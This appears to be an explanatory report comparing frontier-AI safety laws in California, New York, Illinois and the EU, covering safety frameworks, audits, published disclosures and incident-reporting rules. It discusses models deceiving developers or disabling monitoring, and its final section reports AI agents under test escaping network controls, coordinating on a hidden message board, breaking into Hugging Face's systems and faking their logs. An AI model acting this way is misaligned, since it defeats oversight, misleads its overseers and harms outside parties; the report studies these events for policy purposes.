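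New York's wording, "describes in detail" and "handles", requires more explanation than California's "approaches". In California, a developer might write that it approaches outside assessment by seeking expert views where useful. In New York, it would probably have to say what kind of experts it uses, at what stage of development and with what access, or explain just as fully why it uses its own staff. No court has interpreted either phrase, and neither requires a particular level of safety.

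New York's wording could make California's law stricter in practice. A company that publishes one framework for both states has to include the detail that New York requires, and California can then enforce that detail. The company could avoid this by publishing a separate framework for each state, though it might have to explain why they differ.

New York's new office might use its rulemaking power to specify how much detail is enough. The statute's examples of further requirements all concern information, such as sending frameworks to the office. A rule setting a maximum level of risk would be hard to defend as implementing the statute, which contains no such limit.

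### The safety limit that New York repealed

The June 2025 version of RAISE banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". In *New York's RAISE Act*, a guide for the law firm Jones Walker, Loring (2026) says critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model committing a serious crime with little human involvement.

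The bill gave no figure for an "unreasonable" risk. Each developer would have decided for itself before release whether a risk was unreasonable, and the Attorney General could have challenged that decision in court. Developers might still have disagreed about how much risk the law allowed, but they could not have settled the question by writing a lenient framework, as they can now.

The bill also required developers to keep records of their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests. The requirement didn't prescribe which tests to run, but it would have let an outsider with access to the records discover that a reassuring score came from weak prompts or from stopping too early, which a summary in a transparency report seldom allows.

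Another clause required developers to state their safety requirements specifically enough for someone to readily determine whether they had followed them. The closest wording left in the current text is "describes in detail", but a company can describe a procedure at length without making clear what would count as a breach.

The March 2026 amendment removed the ban, the requirement for replicable test records and the specificity clause. It also dropped a provision that would have covered small models distilled from frontier models. Loring also lists annual independent audits among the signed law's requirements, and wrote in January that nobody had said publicly whether they would be kept. The text from the New York State Senate contains no audit requirement.

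The new article forbids some releases, but for administrative reasons. From January, a large frontier developer must file an up-to-date disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs before it can lawfully build, release or run a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so a developer could file it accurately however dangerous its model was.

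### What the EU rules add

Article 55 of the AI Act puts four main duties on developers of models with systemic risk. Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024) summarises them as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, dealing with serious incidents, and protecting it against cyberattacks.

*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the evaluation to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing (red teaming), which the developer must document. This minimum rises as methods improve. If the leading laboratories start using expert biologists for a test that others still run as a multiple-choice quiz, the others risk falling behind the state of the art. Under the California and New York laws, they could keep the quiz if their frameworks allowed it.

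The Act also requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, including their sources, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, so a developer that finds a serious danger must do more than publish it. The Act doesn't specify how far the developer must reduce the risk, so the Code of Practice has to define how a company can apply this duty to a particular model.

The Code's safety chapter does this in four steps. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template framework based mainly on the chapter, with separate headings for the first three:

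1. The developer identifies the systemic risks that its model could pose.
2. It analyses each one. It works out how the harm could come about and uses that account to design tests. Finally, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It compares the result with acceptance criteria that it has specified, and determines whether the risk is acceptable.
4. It decides, based on that determination, whether to go on developing, selling or using the model.

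The order matters because a developer that chose its criteria after seeing the results could accept almost anything. Signatories also commit to protections that "ensure the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under these two commitments, a signatory that finds a risk unacceptable and releases the model anyway can't claim to have followed the Code.

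In the same chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods for these steps, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. They must keep checking whether their protections work, and they use what they learn after release in their analysis.

However, each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter "a minimum standard of practice", which is accurate in the sense that every signatory has to follow the same process. Two signatories can still reach different answers about the same risk unless the AI Office objects.

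The Code is stricter than the state laws on outside testing. By default, it requires independent external evaluators to test the model, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A signatory can skip this only if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

The exception for similar models spares companies from repeating work for minor updates, but it relies partly on comparable benchmark scores. If a company added a large collection of virology papers to its training data, the new model might score the same as the old one on general benchmarks while giving much better help with a pathogen. Whether the company could claim the exception would depend on how closely it had to examine that difference.

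The exception for a lack of evaluators could matter more in the next few years. Wiblin says there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth. If more developers look for outside evaluators at the same time, more of them can honestly report that they found none. A developer in no hurry might wait for an evaluator, while its rival uses the exception and releases first.

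### One dangerous model under each law

A hypothetical large American AI company is subject to all three laws and has signed the Code. It runs a test that serves as a proxy for planning a biological attack. Novices with only a search engine complete 10 percent of the steps. Novices who also use the new model complete 40 percent, which is 30 percentage points higher. After the company adds filters, novices using the model complete 18 percent, 8 points above the search-only group.

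The comparison with a search engine matters legally because both state laws exclude risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form without an AI model. If the model only repeated search results, the laboratory could argue that it posed no catastrophic risk as the statutes define it, but a 30-point rise makes that argument difficult.

In California and New York, the outcome depends on the laboratory's own written framework. One framework might forbid the release of any model that raises novices' success by more than 5 points, another might set the limit at 10, and a third might leave the decision to senior managers after they weigh the test results.

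| | Limit of 5 points | Limit of 10 points | Managers weigh the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without filters (rise of 30 points) | Breach | Breach | Lawful if the managers weighed the results |
| Release with filters (rise of 8 points) | Breach | Lawful | Lawful if the managers weighed the results |

A framework that leaves the choice to managers might not be detailed enough for New York, but the company could fix that by describing the managers' meeting more fully, without changing the decision. So the same model, with the same filters, could be illegal for one company to release and legal for its competitor, and the stricter company would lose the sales.

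The company with the 5-point limit could also raise it to 10. It would have 30 days to publish its justification and could already be selling the model by then. Neither statute specifies which version the company must follow in the meantime. A careful lawyer would advise publishing first, but that would delay the release only by the time it takes to write the justification.

Neither state law allows the state to block a model's release, even for a clear breach. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty afterwards. Loring lists injunctions (court orders to stop) among the remedies under RAISE, but the article that RAISE adds to state law provides only for penalties. It leaves remedies under other laws intact.

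The repealed version of RAISE would have treated the unfiltered release differently, because a 30-point rise with no protection looks like an unreasonable risk if success could kill 100 people, regardless of the company's framework. The filtered release is a harder case. A court would have had to decide whether the remaining 8-point rise was reasonable, probably after hearing experts disagree about how well the test predicts a real attack.

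In the EU, the laboratory couldn't lawfully release the model without protections, because Article 55 requires it to reduce the risk it has found. The Code also requires signatories to specify their acceptance criteria, so a framework that left everything to managers' judgment wouldn't comply. With filters in place, a company whose criterion was 5 points would have to improve its protections or hold the model back. A company whose criterion was 10 points could release it unless the Commission challenged the criterion as too lenient.

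A company that had not signed the Code might defend a 10-point limit as part of the "alternative adequate means of compliance" that *Article 55* requires, but it would still have to justify the limit. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists model recalls and access to models among the Commission's enforcement powers. No official has to approve the model before release, so the Commission might act only after people had begun to use it.

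As written, only the EU rules would block the unfiltered release regardless of what the company had promised. None of the three laws clearly permits or prohibits the filtered release. The filtered release is probably the more realistic case, since a company that finds a serious danger usually adds some protection, and competitors are then more likely to differ over how much is enough.

### Who checks the developer

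All of these outcomes assume that the 8-point figure is right. An outside evaluator, who tests the model, might use better methods and find that the filters leave a rise of 15 points. A compliance auditor, who examines the company, might find that its staff ran only half of the test it promised in its framework. A developer that faced neither check could make both mistakes without anyone outside the company noticing.

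SB 53 requires neither kind of check. ARI complains that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* still described AI safety claims as relying entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they had selected.

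Whistleblowers are therefore more important in California than they might be under a law that required audits. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a violation, and large developers must give them a way to report concerns internally and anonymously. These employees may know that a test was incomplete, but they are less useful when the test has a flaw that nobody at the company has noticed.

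Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring compliance audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still groups it with them as legislation about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. That grouping makes sense, because a compliance audit holds a company to rules without making them stricter. An auditor applying the 10-point limit in the example would fail the company that exceeded it and pass the one that released its model at 8 points.

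An Illinois audit could still help other states. The large developers generally use the same models and testing teams nationwide, so if an Illinois auditor found that a developer had skipped a test, the developer might also have breached the framework that California enforces. California's Attorney General would have to learn of the finding to act on it.

California has so far regulated AI auditors without requiring audits. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which a legal guide published by Mondaq describes as the first American rules on who may audit AI. From January 2029, AB 1405 will allow only auditors registered with the state to offer or carry out audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law.

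The registered auditors must be independent. They can't review their own earlier work or take on a job if a financial interest would reasonably be expected to affect their judgment. They also can't assign an audit to anyone who was materially responsible for its subject at the client company during the previous 12 months. Their reports must state what they examined, what they found, whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and how it should fix any deficiencies.

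SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved auditors, called independent verification organizations, which must show expertise in assessing AI risks. An earlier version would have required a state commission to write minimum compliance standards and "advanced safety standards", according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. The state must now publish criteria for who can become a verifier, but these criteria do not set how safe a model must be.

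Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. SB 813 encourages audits by making them "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by a model. A company that expects to be sued might think an audit worth the cost, especially if customers also want an independent report. Other companies can save money by not having one.

The audit laws can still combine with SB 53 to create a binding duty. If a developer promises a yearly outside compliance audit in its framework, SB 53 requires it to keep that promise, and from 2029 AB 1405 would bar it from hiring an unregistered firm for the audit. But a developer that made no such promise would have no such duty, and one that no longer wanted the audits could remove the promise from its framework.

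### California's proposals for compulsory checks

Newsom has since moved towards the outside checks that he declined to impose in 2024. According to ARI, he had already said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, told the Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for the new verifiers by 1 May 2027 and set up the registry of auditors by 1 December 2027.

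The order also asked the agency to study four changes to the law, but put no new duties on developers itself. The changes could require large developers to admit verifiers to their laboratories, submit their frameworks and risk assessments for independent verification, build a tested "kill switch", and report more incidents in which they lose control of a model. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of these ideas, including the kill switch, were in the bill Newsom had vetoed.

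The November recommendations went further than the order. Besides baseline standards and independent testing, they include the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

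The baseline standards would be the most important change for the imagined laboratory before release. If the state set a limit of 5 points, a competitor could no longer gain an advantage by choosing a limit of 10. The current differences might remain, however, if the standards only required "appropriate" testing. The shutdown power would matter later, once the model became an immediate danger and the company failed to act.

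Wiblin says the plan would require companies to prove that they comply. If a company couldn't, a court could require it to prove compliance before developing its models further. Evaluators would have access to the staff and information they needed, and the state would see their findings without redactions. Companies would also have to test whether a shutdown could fail because a model resisted it or copied its weights elsewhere.

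The panel behind the recommendations also suggested that state officials might assign evaluations instead of letting companies hire their own auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories to get more work, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also wanted the state to license verifiers and be able to revoke their licences if they lost their independence or expertise.

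This would keep a strict evaluator from losing business to a lenient one. Without it, auditors could face the same kind of competition that the laws are meant to limit among developers. It wouldn't solve the shortage of evaluators, though. If the state required outside testing before enough qualified people could do it, it would have to delay models, accept shallow tests or grant exceptions like those the EU already has.

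None of these recommendations is law. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to work quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Wiblin points out that when Becerra welcomed the report, he also named standards and independent verification, but not the cap on recursive self-improvement.

By default, a law that California passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses, though Wiblin thinks that would make the strongest rules harder to pass. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended.

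## What developers must publish and what they have published

Neither California nor New York requires developers to hire an outside evaluator, so customers and journalists have to judge a developer's safety work mainly from the documents it publishes. In both states, developers must publish most of the required information on their websites, while one regular report stays confidential. Under the EU rules, developers instead send most of the required information to the AI Office, and the public sees only part of it.

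### Who sees what

The EU column below describes a company that has signed the Code of Practice and offers a model with systemic risk.

| Information | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, for large developers | Full text to the AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| Changes to the framework | New version and reasons public within 30 days | New version to the AI Office |
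| Report on a new model | Public, but only large developers must include risk results | Model report to the AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| Technical documentation | Not required | AI Office can request it |
| Training data | Not required by SB 53 or RAISE, but a separate California law, AB 2013, requires a public summary | Public summary |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary to a state office, by default every three months | No separate summary |

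The trade publication CIO Dive notes that the EU rules require technical documentation, for officials to review, on how the company designed, trained and tested the model. Developers must also publish a summary of the training material. The Commission issued a template in July 2025, so every company's summary has the same headings. The summary mainly helps copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work, and it contains little information about whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

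Signatories also give the AI Office their safety framework and, normally by the time a model reaches the European market, a model report. The report contains the results of their risk assessment and their reasons for accepting the remaining risk. They must publish summaries of the two documents only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. People in Europe may therefore learn more about a model's dangers from what its developer publishes for California than from what the EU rules make public.

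The transparency report that the states require can be very short. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has to give only contact details and basic facts about the model, with nothing about safety tests. A large developer has to add only summaries of its safety work. Developers must publish the report before or when they release the model.

A company must also publish a report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, but neither statute defines the phrase. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, the developer's framework must explain how the company decides what qualifies. For example, a company might update a model every month and treat a gain of 10 points on its biology test as substantial. If each update adds 2 points and the company compares it only with the previous month's version, the score can rise by 24 points in a year without a new report.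 If the company compares each update with the last version it reported on, the fifth one requires a report. A framework could use either rule, so a reader would need to notice which one it uses.

### Redactions and summaries

A company may black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full version for five years. Neither California nor New York requires the company to send the full version to an official. In its first framework for SB 53, xAI (2025) wrote that it might show unredacted documents to vetted outside testers or government agencies, but it didn't promise to.

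These rules give readers limited protection because the state laws require summaries of risk assessments rather than the assessments themselves. A company with a 60-page report on its biology tests could publish all of it with eight pages blacked out, and would then have to explain the redactions. It could instead publish one paragraph stating that the model stayed below the company's threshold. It would have no redactions to explain, and readers could not tell from the paragraph how much the company had left out. The ban on misleading statements would apply only if the omission gave a materially false impression.

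### The confidential summaries of internal use

A company may use a new model for months before anyone outside knows it exists. During that time, the summaries of risk from internal use may be the only required documents that cover it. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) links to a secure portal where developers submit these summaries and both developers and the public can report incidents.

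New York has more control than California over when the summaries arrive. A company in California can replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by notifying the state in writing, while in New York the state's new office must agree to the change. National Law Review reports that current guidance from the New York regulator sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, so a summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April.

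Both laws require a summary of "any assessment" of these risks, but neither lists what the summary must contain. A company that assessed nothing during a quarter could argue that it has nothing to send. An official could check that claim against the company's framework, which must explain how the company assesses risks from internal use. If the company committed in its framework to an assessment before every major internal use, a missing summary would look suspicious in a quarter when it had a powerful new model.

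New York's office can also do more with what it learns. The text from the New York State Senate lets it pass the summaries to other government bodies and requires it to consider sending them to the Attorney General. California's matching clause covers incident reports and employees' reports but doesn't mention the summaries, and the state's yearly public reports cover the same two subjects. New York's yearly report may include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as it reveals no trade secrets or security details. New Yorkers might therefore one day read, in general terms, what companies have found when using their own models.

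The value of confidential reports depends on whether the officials who receive them can understand them. California's office has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* with Ziosi and colleagues.

### What the five largest developers have published

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a new or revised framework since December 2025, but they organise the documents differently.

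Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. It was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. Anthropic said it would use the same document for "other regulatory requirements" and keep it separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

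xAI dated its first SB 53 framework 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect. It stated that the document complied with California's law and copied the statute's definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote. The next version took effect on 30 June 2026, about a month before the Commission gained its power to enforce the EU rules. In that version, xAI (2026) used the steps and vocabulary of the EU Code, such as "systemic risk acceptance determination", and didn't mention SB 53.

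OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the clearest case of one public document serving several jurisdictions. OpenAI (2026) released it on 28 May and said it explained how the company's practices fit both California's law and the EU Code. It is the framework that California law requires and also the public summary of a separate safety framework for the EU, so European officials presumably have a fuller account than Californians can read. Much like Anthropic, OpenAI keeps a separate document for its own approach to severe risks, the older Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law.

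Google and Meta present their frameworks as general company rules for severe risks. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (8 April 2026) announced a "significantly updated and more rigorous" framework and a Safety & Preparedness Report for its model Muse Spark. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* focuses on chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control.

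Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, followed on 17 April. A newsletter summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes two main changes. Google added an early warning level, at which it begins to assess and reduce a risk before a model reaches the "critical" level. It also raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a government.

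When a company writes one document to comply with several laws, readers in one place can benefit from requirements in another. OpenAI and xAI both list harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, among the risks they consider. The EU Code requires signatories to cover this risk, while the states' definition of catastrophic risk would seldom include it. Californians can now read what both companies have written about it, though OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and has not yet set risk levels for it. California might struggle to enforce promises about manipulation, because SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk.

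### Two developers on biological weapons

A business choosing between OpenAI and xAI might want to know whose models would give less help to someone planning a biological attack. Each company's transparency report must describe assessments made under that company's own framework, so the business would have to start by comparing the rules in the two frameworks.

| | OpenAI, May 2026 | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, June 2026 |
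|---|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | How much the model could help a novice or an expert | How often the model answers restricted questions | How likely and how severe the harm would be |
| Main threshold | Meaningful help for novices in making a known biological or chemical threat | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered | No figure given |
| Basis for release | Judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable, using all the evidence | Answer rate below the threshold | Judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable, using all the evidence |

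OpenAI sorts models into three tiers. A Tier 1 model gives little advantage over public information, or a minor one to experts. A Tier 2 model gives meaningful help to people with basic technical training. A Tier 3 model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or create one from start to finish without a human. OpenAI can still release a model that reaches a higher tier if it decides that the remaining risk is acceptable with its safeguards in place.

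In December, xAI measured how many restricted biology and chemistry questions its model answered, the number on which it had based its limit. The questions came from a set of harmless and restricted ones that xAI had built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. This mainly tests whether the safeguards work, whereas OpenAI's tiers describe what the model can do.

The two methods could rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. In a hypothetical test, Model A answers 4 of 100 restricted questions, but its answers are as good as an expert's. Model B answers 10, but only with material anyone could find online. Model A meets xAI's December limit and Model B doesn't. On OpenAI's scale, Model A could reach Tier 2 while Model B stays in Tier 1. A reader who saw "below our threshold" in one report and "Tier 2" in another couldn't tell which model was safer.

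The chance of getting an answer also depends on how many times people try. If a model answers 4 percent of restricted questions and an attacker words the same request 20 different ways, the chance of at least one answer is about 56 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. The real chance is usually lower, because a filter that blocks one wording will often block similar ones. Even so, a published rate means little unless the company also states whether its testers rephrased their questions. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better methods may reveal more capabilities.

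Companies can also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares novices who use its model with novices who have the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. Another company might instead use novices with a 2026 search engine, which may show AI-written answers, as its comparison group. If novices complete 10 percent of a task with the 2021 tools, 25 percent with the 2026 search engine and 40 percent with the new model, a company could honestly report a rise of 30 percentage points using OpenAI's method or 15 using the other.

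Comparing xAI with OpenAI became harder in June, even though their documents had become more alike. xAI replaced its December limit with a general test of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Two consecutive sentences on how it judges that risk match OpenAI's May framework word for word. In one of them, xAI says it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI lists its tiers in tables, but xAI's framework doesn't list any tiers.

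xAI's December framework also named public tests, which gave outsiders something to compare. One, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Another, BioLP-bench, gives the model a biological procedure that contains a mistake and checks whether the model can find it. If two developers published scores on the same version of such a test, with the same safeguards and number of attempts, a reader could at least compare the models' knowledge. The June framework lists types of tests but no longer names these.

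The published reasoning on nuclear weapons is easier to follow, but it still provides no common measure for comparing the models' nuclear knowledge. In December, xAI concluded that its models posed an acceptable risk because it was reasonably confident that they had not trained on secret nuclear information and thought that strict controls on nuclear material would stop anyone from using the models' output. OpenAI makes a similar point about scarce materials but adds that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. Meta's three areas don't include nuclear weapons by name, although the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk does.

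Security is somewhat easier to compare, because companies can name the attackers they want to keep out. In December, xAI said its security could stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. In June, it promised to maintain a security goal that also covered insiders and state-sponsored attackers. On paper, this change is broader than the one Google made in April. Only a test by outsiders could show whether either company's defences would hold.

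### What would make the reports comparable

California's legislature called for "standardized" reporting, but the law standardizes only the subjects a company must cover. It doesn't prescribe a test, a unit or a baseline. The EU has a standard template for the training-data summary that companies must publish, but no similar template applies to the public reports on catastrophic risk.

Officials could fix part of this without setting a safety limit. They could ask every large developer to report the same few facts about each test: which version of the model it used, whether the safeguards were on, how many attempts counted and what the comparison group had. A company could still choose its own threshold, but readers could see how strict it was. New York's office might try this through its power to write rules. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California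 still faces as it puts SB 53 into practice.

Publishing more detail could also help attackers. A list of the questions that a filter fails to block would be useful to someone planning misuse, so companies have a good reason to withhold some results. They could share those results with officials in confidence and publish the total score and the test conditions.

Independent scores, such as those by Stelling and colleagues, offer another way to compare companies. But all five developers have published new frameworks since that study, so its ranking may no longer hold.

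Scores based on written promises can also reward a measurable limit that is too lenient. Under the loss-of-control section of its December framework, xAI would release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. A model that lied in 49 percent of cases would pass. An assessor could give xAI credit for setting a measurable limit, but might give it very little if they also judged how strict the limit was.

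Readers can sometimes see how a company's thinking has changed even when its documents can't be compared cleanly. In December, xAI reported that outside assessments had found its models less skilled at cyberattacks than a human professional, so it relied on training them to refuse harmful requests. Six months later, it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers "meaningful uplift", and it also described filters and monitoring. The later statement was about frontier models in general, so it doesn't show how far xAI's own models had improved. But customers and officials could see that the company now took the danger more seriously, and could ask for the evidence.

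ARI considers SB 53 too weak to be a national standard, but accepts that the law lets the public and independent experts criticise companies' practices. The comparison of xAI's two frameworks supports this, because anyone who has both versions can find the missing limits with some work.

### System cards before the laws

The large developers were already publishing system cards in 2025, but some came late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later.

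SB 53 would now treat these cases differently, assuming that each model met its computing threshold. xAI's delay would be the clearest problem, because a transparency report is due no later than the release. Google called its March version experimental, and the law doesn't count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model as a release. That exception would be hard to apply to a model that the general public could use for ordinary work. Whether OpenAI's explanation was valid would depend on how much computing power it used to train GPT-4.1, which outsiders don't know.

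Some companies also had trouble following their own policies. In the week that Newsom signed SB 53, The Information reported that xAI had failed to follow its safety policy when it released a coding model (Drew, *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*). At that time, a company that broke such a policy mainly risked its reputation.

If companies have published more promptly since January 2026, the state laws may be only part of the reason. The models have become more dangerous, business customers may ask for more evidence, and the EU duties began to apply in August 2025. A fair test would compare the delay between release and publication for many models before and after January 2026, including models from developers that the state laws don't cover. If only the covered developers began publishing faster, the laws would be a likely cause.

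The timing of the new frameworks is more direct evidence of SB 53's influence. Anthropic and xAI both published theirs in the two weeks before the law took effect and named it in the framework or the announcement. The dates and form of these documents are hard to explain without the law, but their content is easier to explain without it. Anthropic wrote that much of its compliance framework grew out of practices it had followed for years, and CSIS found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did.

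## When dangerous incidents must be reported

Frameworks and transparency reports mostly describe how a developer expects to keep a model under control, while officials learn from incident reports when that control has failed. All three laws require incident reports, but they differ on which events count and how quickly a developer must report them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and California officials concluded that the state's law did not require a report.

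### The events each law covers

SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 define a "critical safety incident" in identical words, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The definition has four parts, and an event that meets any one of them is reportable.

| Part | What must have happened | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Someone accessed, changed or copied a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
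| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk came about | Harm resulting from that risk |
| Loss of control | The developer lost control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | None, but the event must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

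An incident involving model weights or loss of control must be reported if it injures even one person. The threshold for catastrophic harm is much higher. Arnold and Llerena read it as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. According to the New York State Senate text, a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

These harm requirements leave out some very dangerous events. If thieves copied the weights of a leading model, neither state would require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report theft and loss of control even without harm, because officials need the information before a disaster happens and will usually hear about the disaster itself anyway.

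Testers often set up situations to see whether a model will deceive its developer. Without the deception part's exclusion for evaluations, a test that elicited deception could itself become a reportable incident. But the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", so a developer could not rely on it if a model disabled its monitoring during a chemistry test.

The EU's category starts from different kinds of harm. As adopted in 2024, Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

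- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A developer could therefore have to report an incident in one place but not in another. One death from a chatbot's false medical advice could be reportable in the EU but not in California or New York. A model that disabled its monitoring but harmed nobody might be reportable in the two states but not under the EU definition.

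### How long a developer has

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, as published in July 2025, sets deadlines for these reports that depend on the type of harm.

| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
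| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a fundamental-rights breach |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same as California | No separate deadline |

The Code's five-day category covers more than the harms listed in Article 3(49), including cases in which someone steals a model's weights or a model copies out its own. A signatory has therefore promised to report within five days the theft that neither state would hear about. A company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, could argue that the Act itself requires no report until one of the listed harms follows.

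The date a reporting deadline starts running can matter as much as its length. Suppose a company reads its logs on 4 March 2027 and sees that its model has deceived it in a way that seems to meet the whole definition of a reportable incident, but its lawyers don't confirm this until 20 March. New York's deadline would probably be 7 March, because the company already had enough facts for a reasonable belief. California's would be 19 March if the company discovered the incident when it read the logs. If discovery means recognising that the event qualifies, California's deadline would be 4 April, 28 days after New York's.

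National Law Review advises companies to record when they learned the relevant facts and who assessed them, and warns against assuming that a report can wait until an investigation ends. A company covered by both laws would also find it hard to tell California that it had not yet discovered an incident it had already reported to New York.

The 24-hour rule applies only when a developer discovers that a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent danger, so the event must already meet the four-part definition. If a terrorist group were about to use a stolen model, the theft would not meet the part on weights, because nobody would have been hurt yet. A sensible company would call the police anyway, but the incident rules don't clearly require it to.

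According to Infobae, New York's emergency notice doesn't replace the 72-hour report to the state. A company that warned the police on the first day would still have to report the incident to the office that runs RAISE.

Neither state requires much detail. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer can choose whether to send an amended report when it learns more. The EU Code requires signatories to send updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after it ends. Those reports must eventually cover the chain of events and its causes, including any safeguards that failed.

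### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. The models were running as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks without step-by-step instructions.

The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

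METR and Redwood Research, another research group, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Mission Local (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a secret message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They believe the agents were looking for the test's materials and solutions. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected to such tests.

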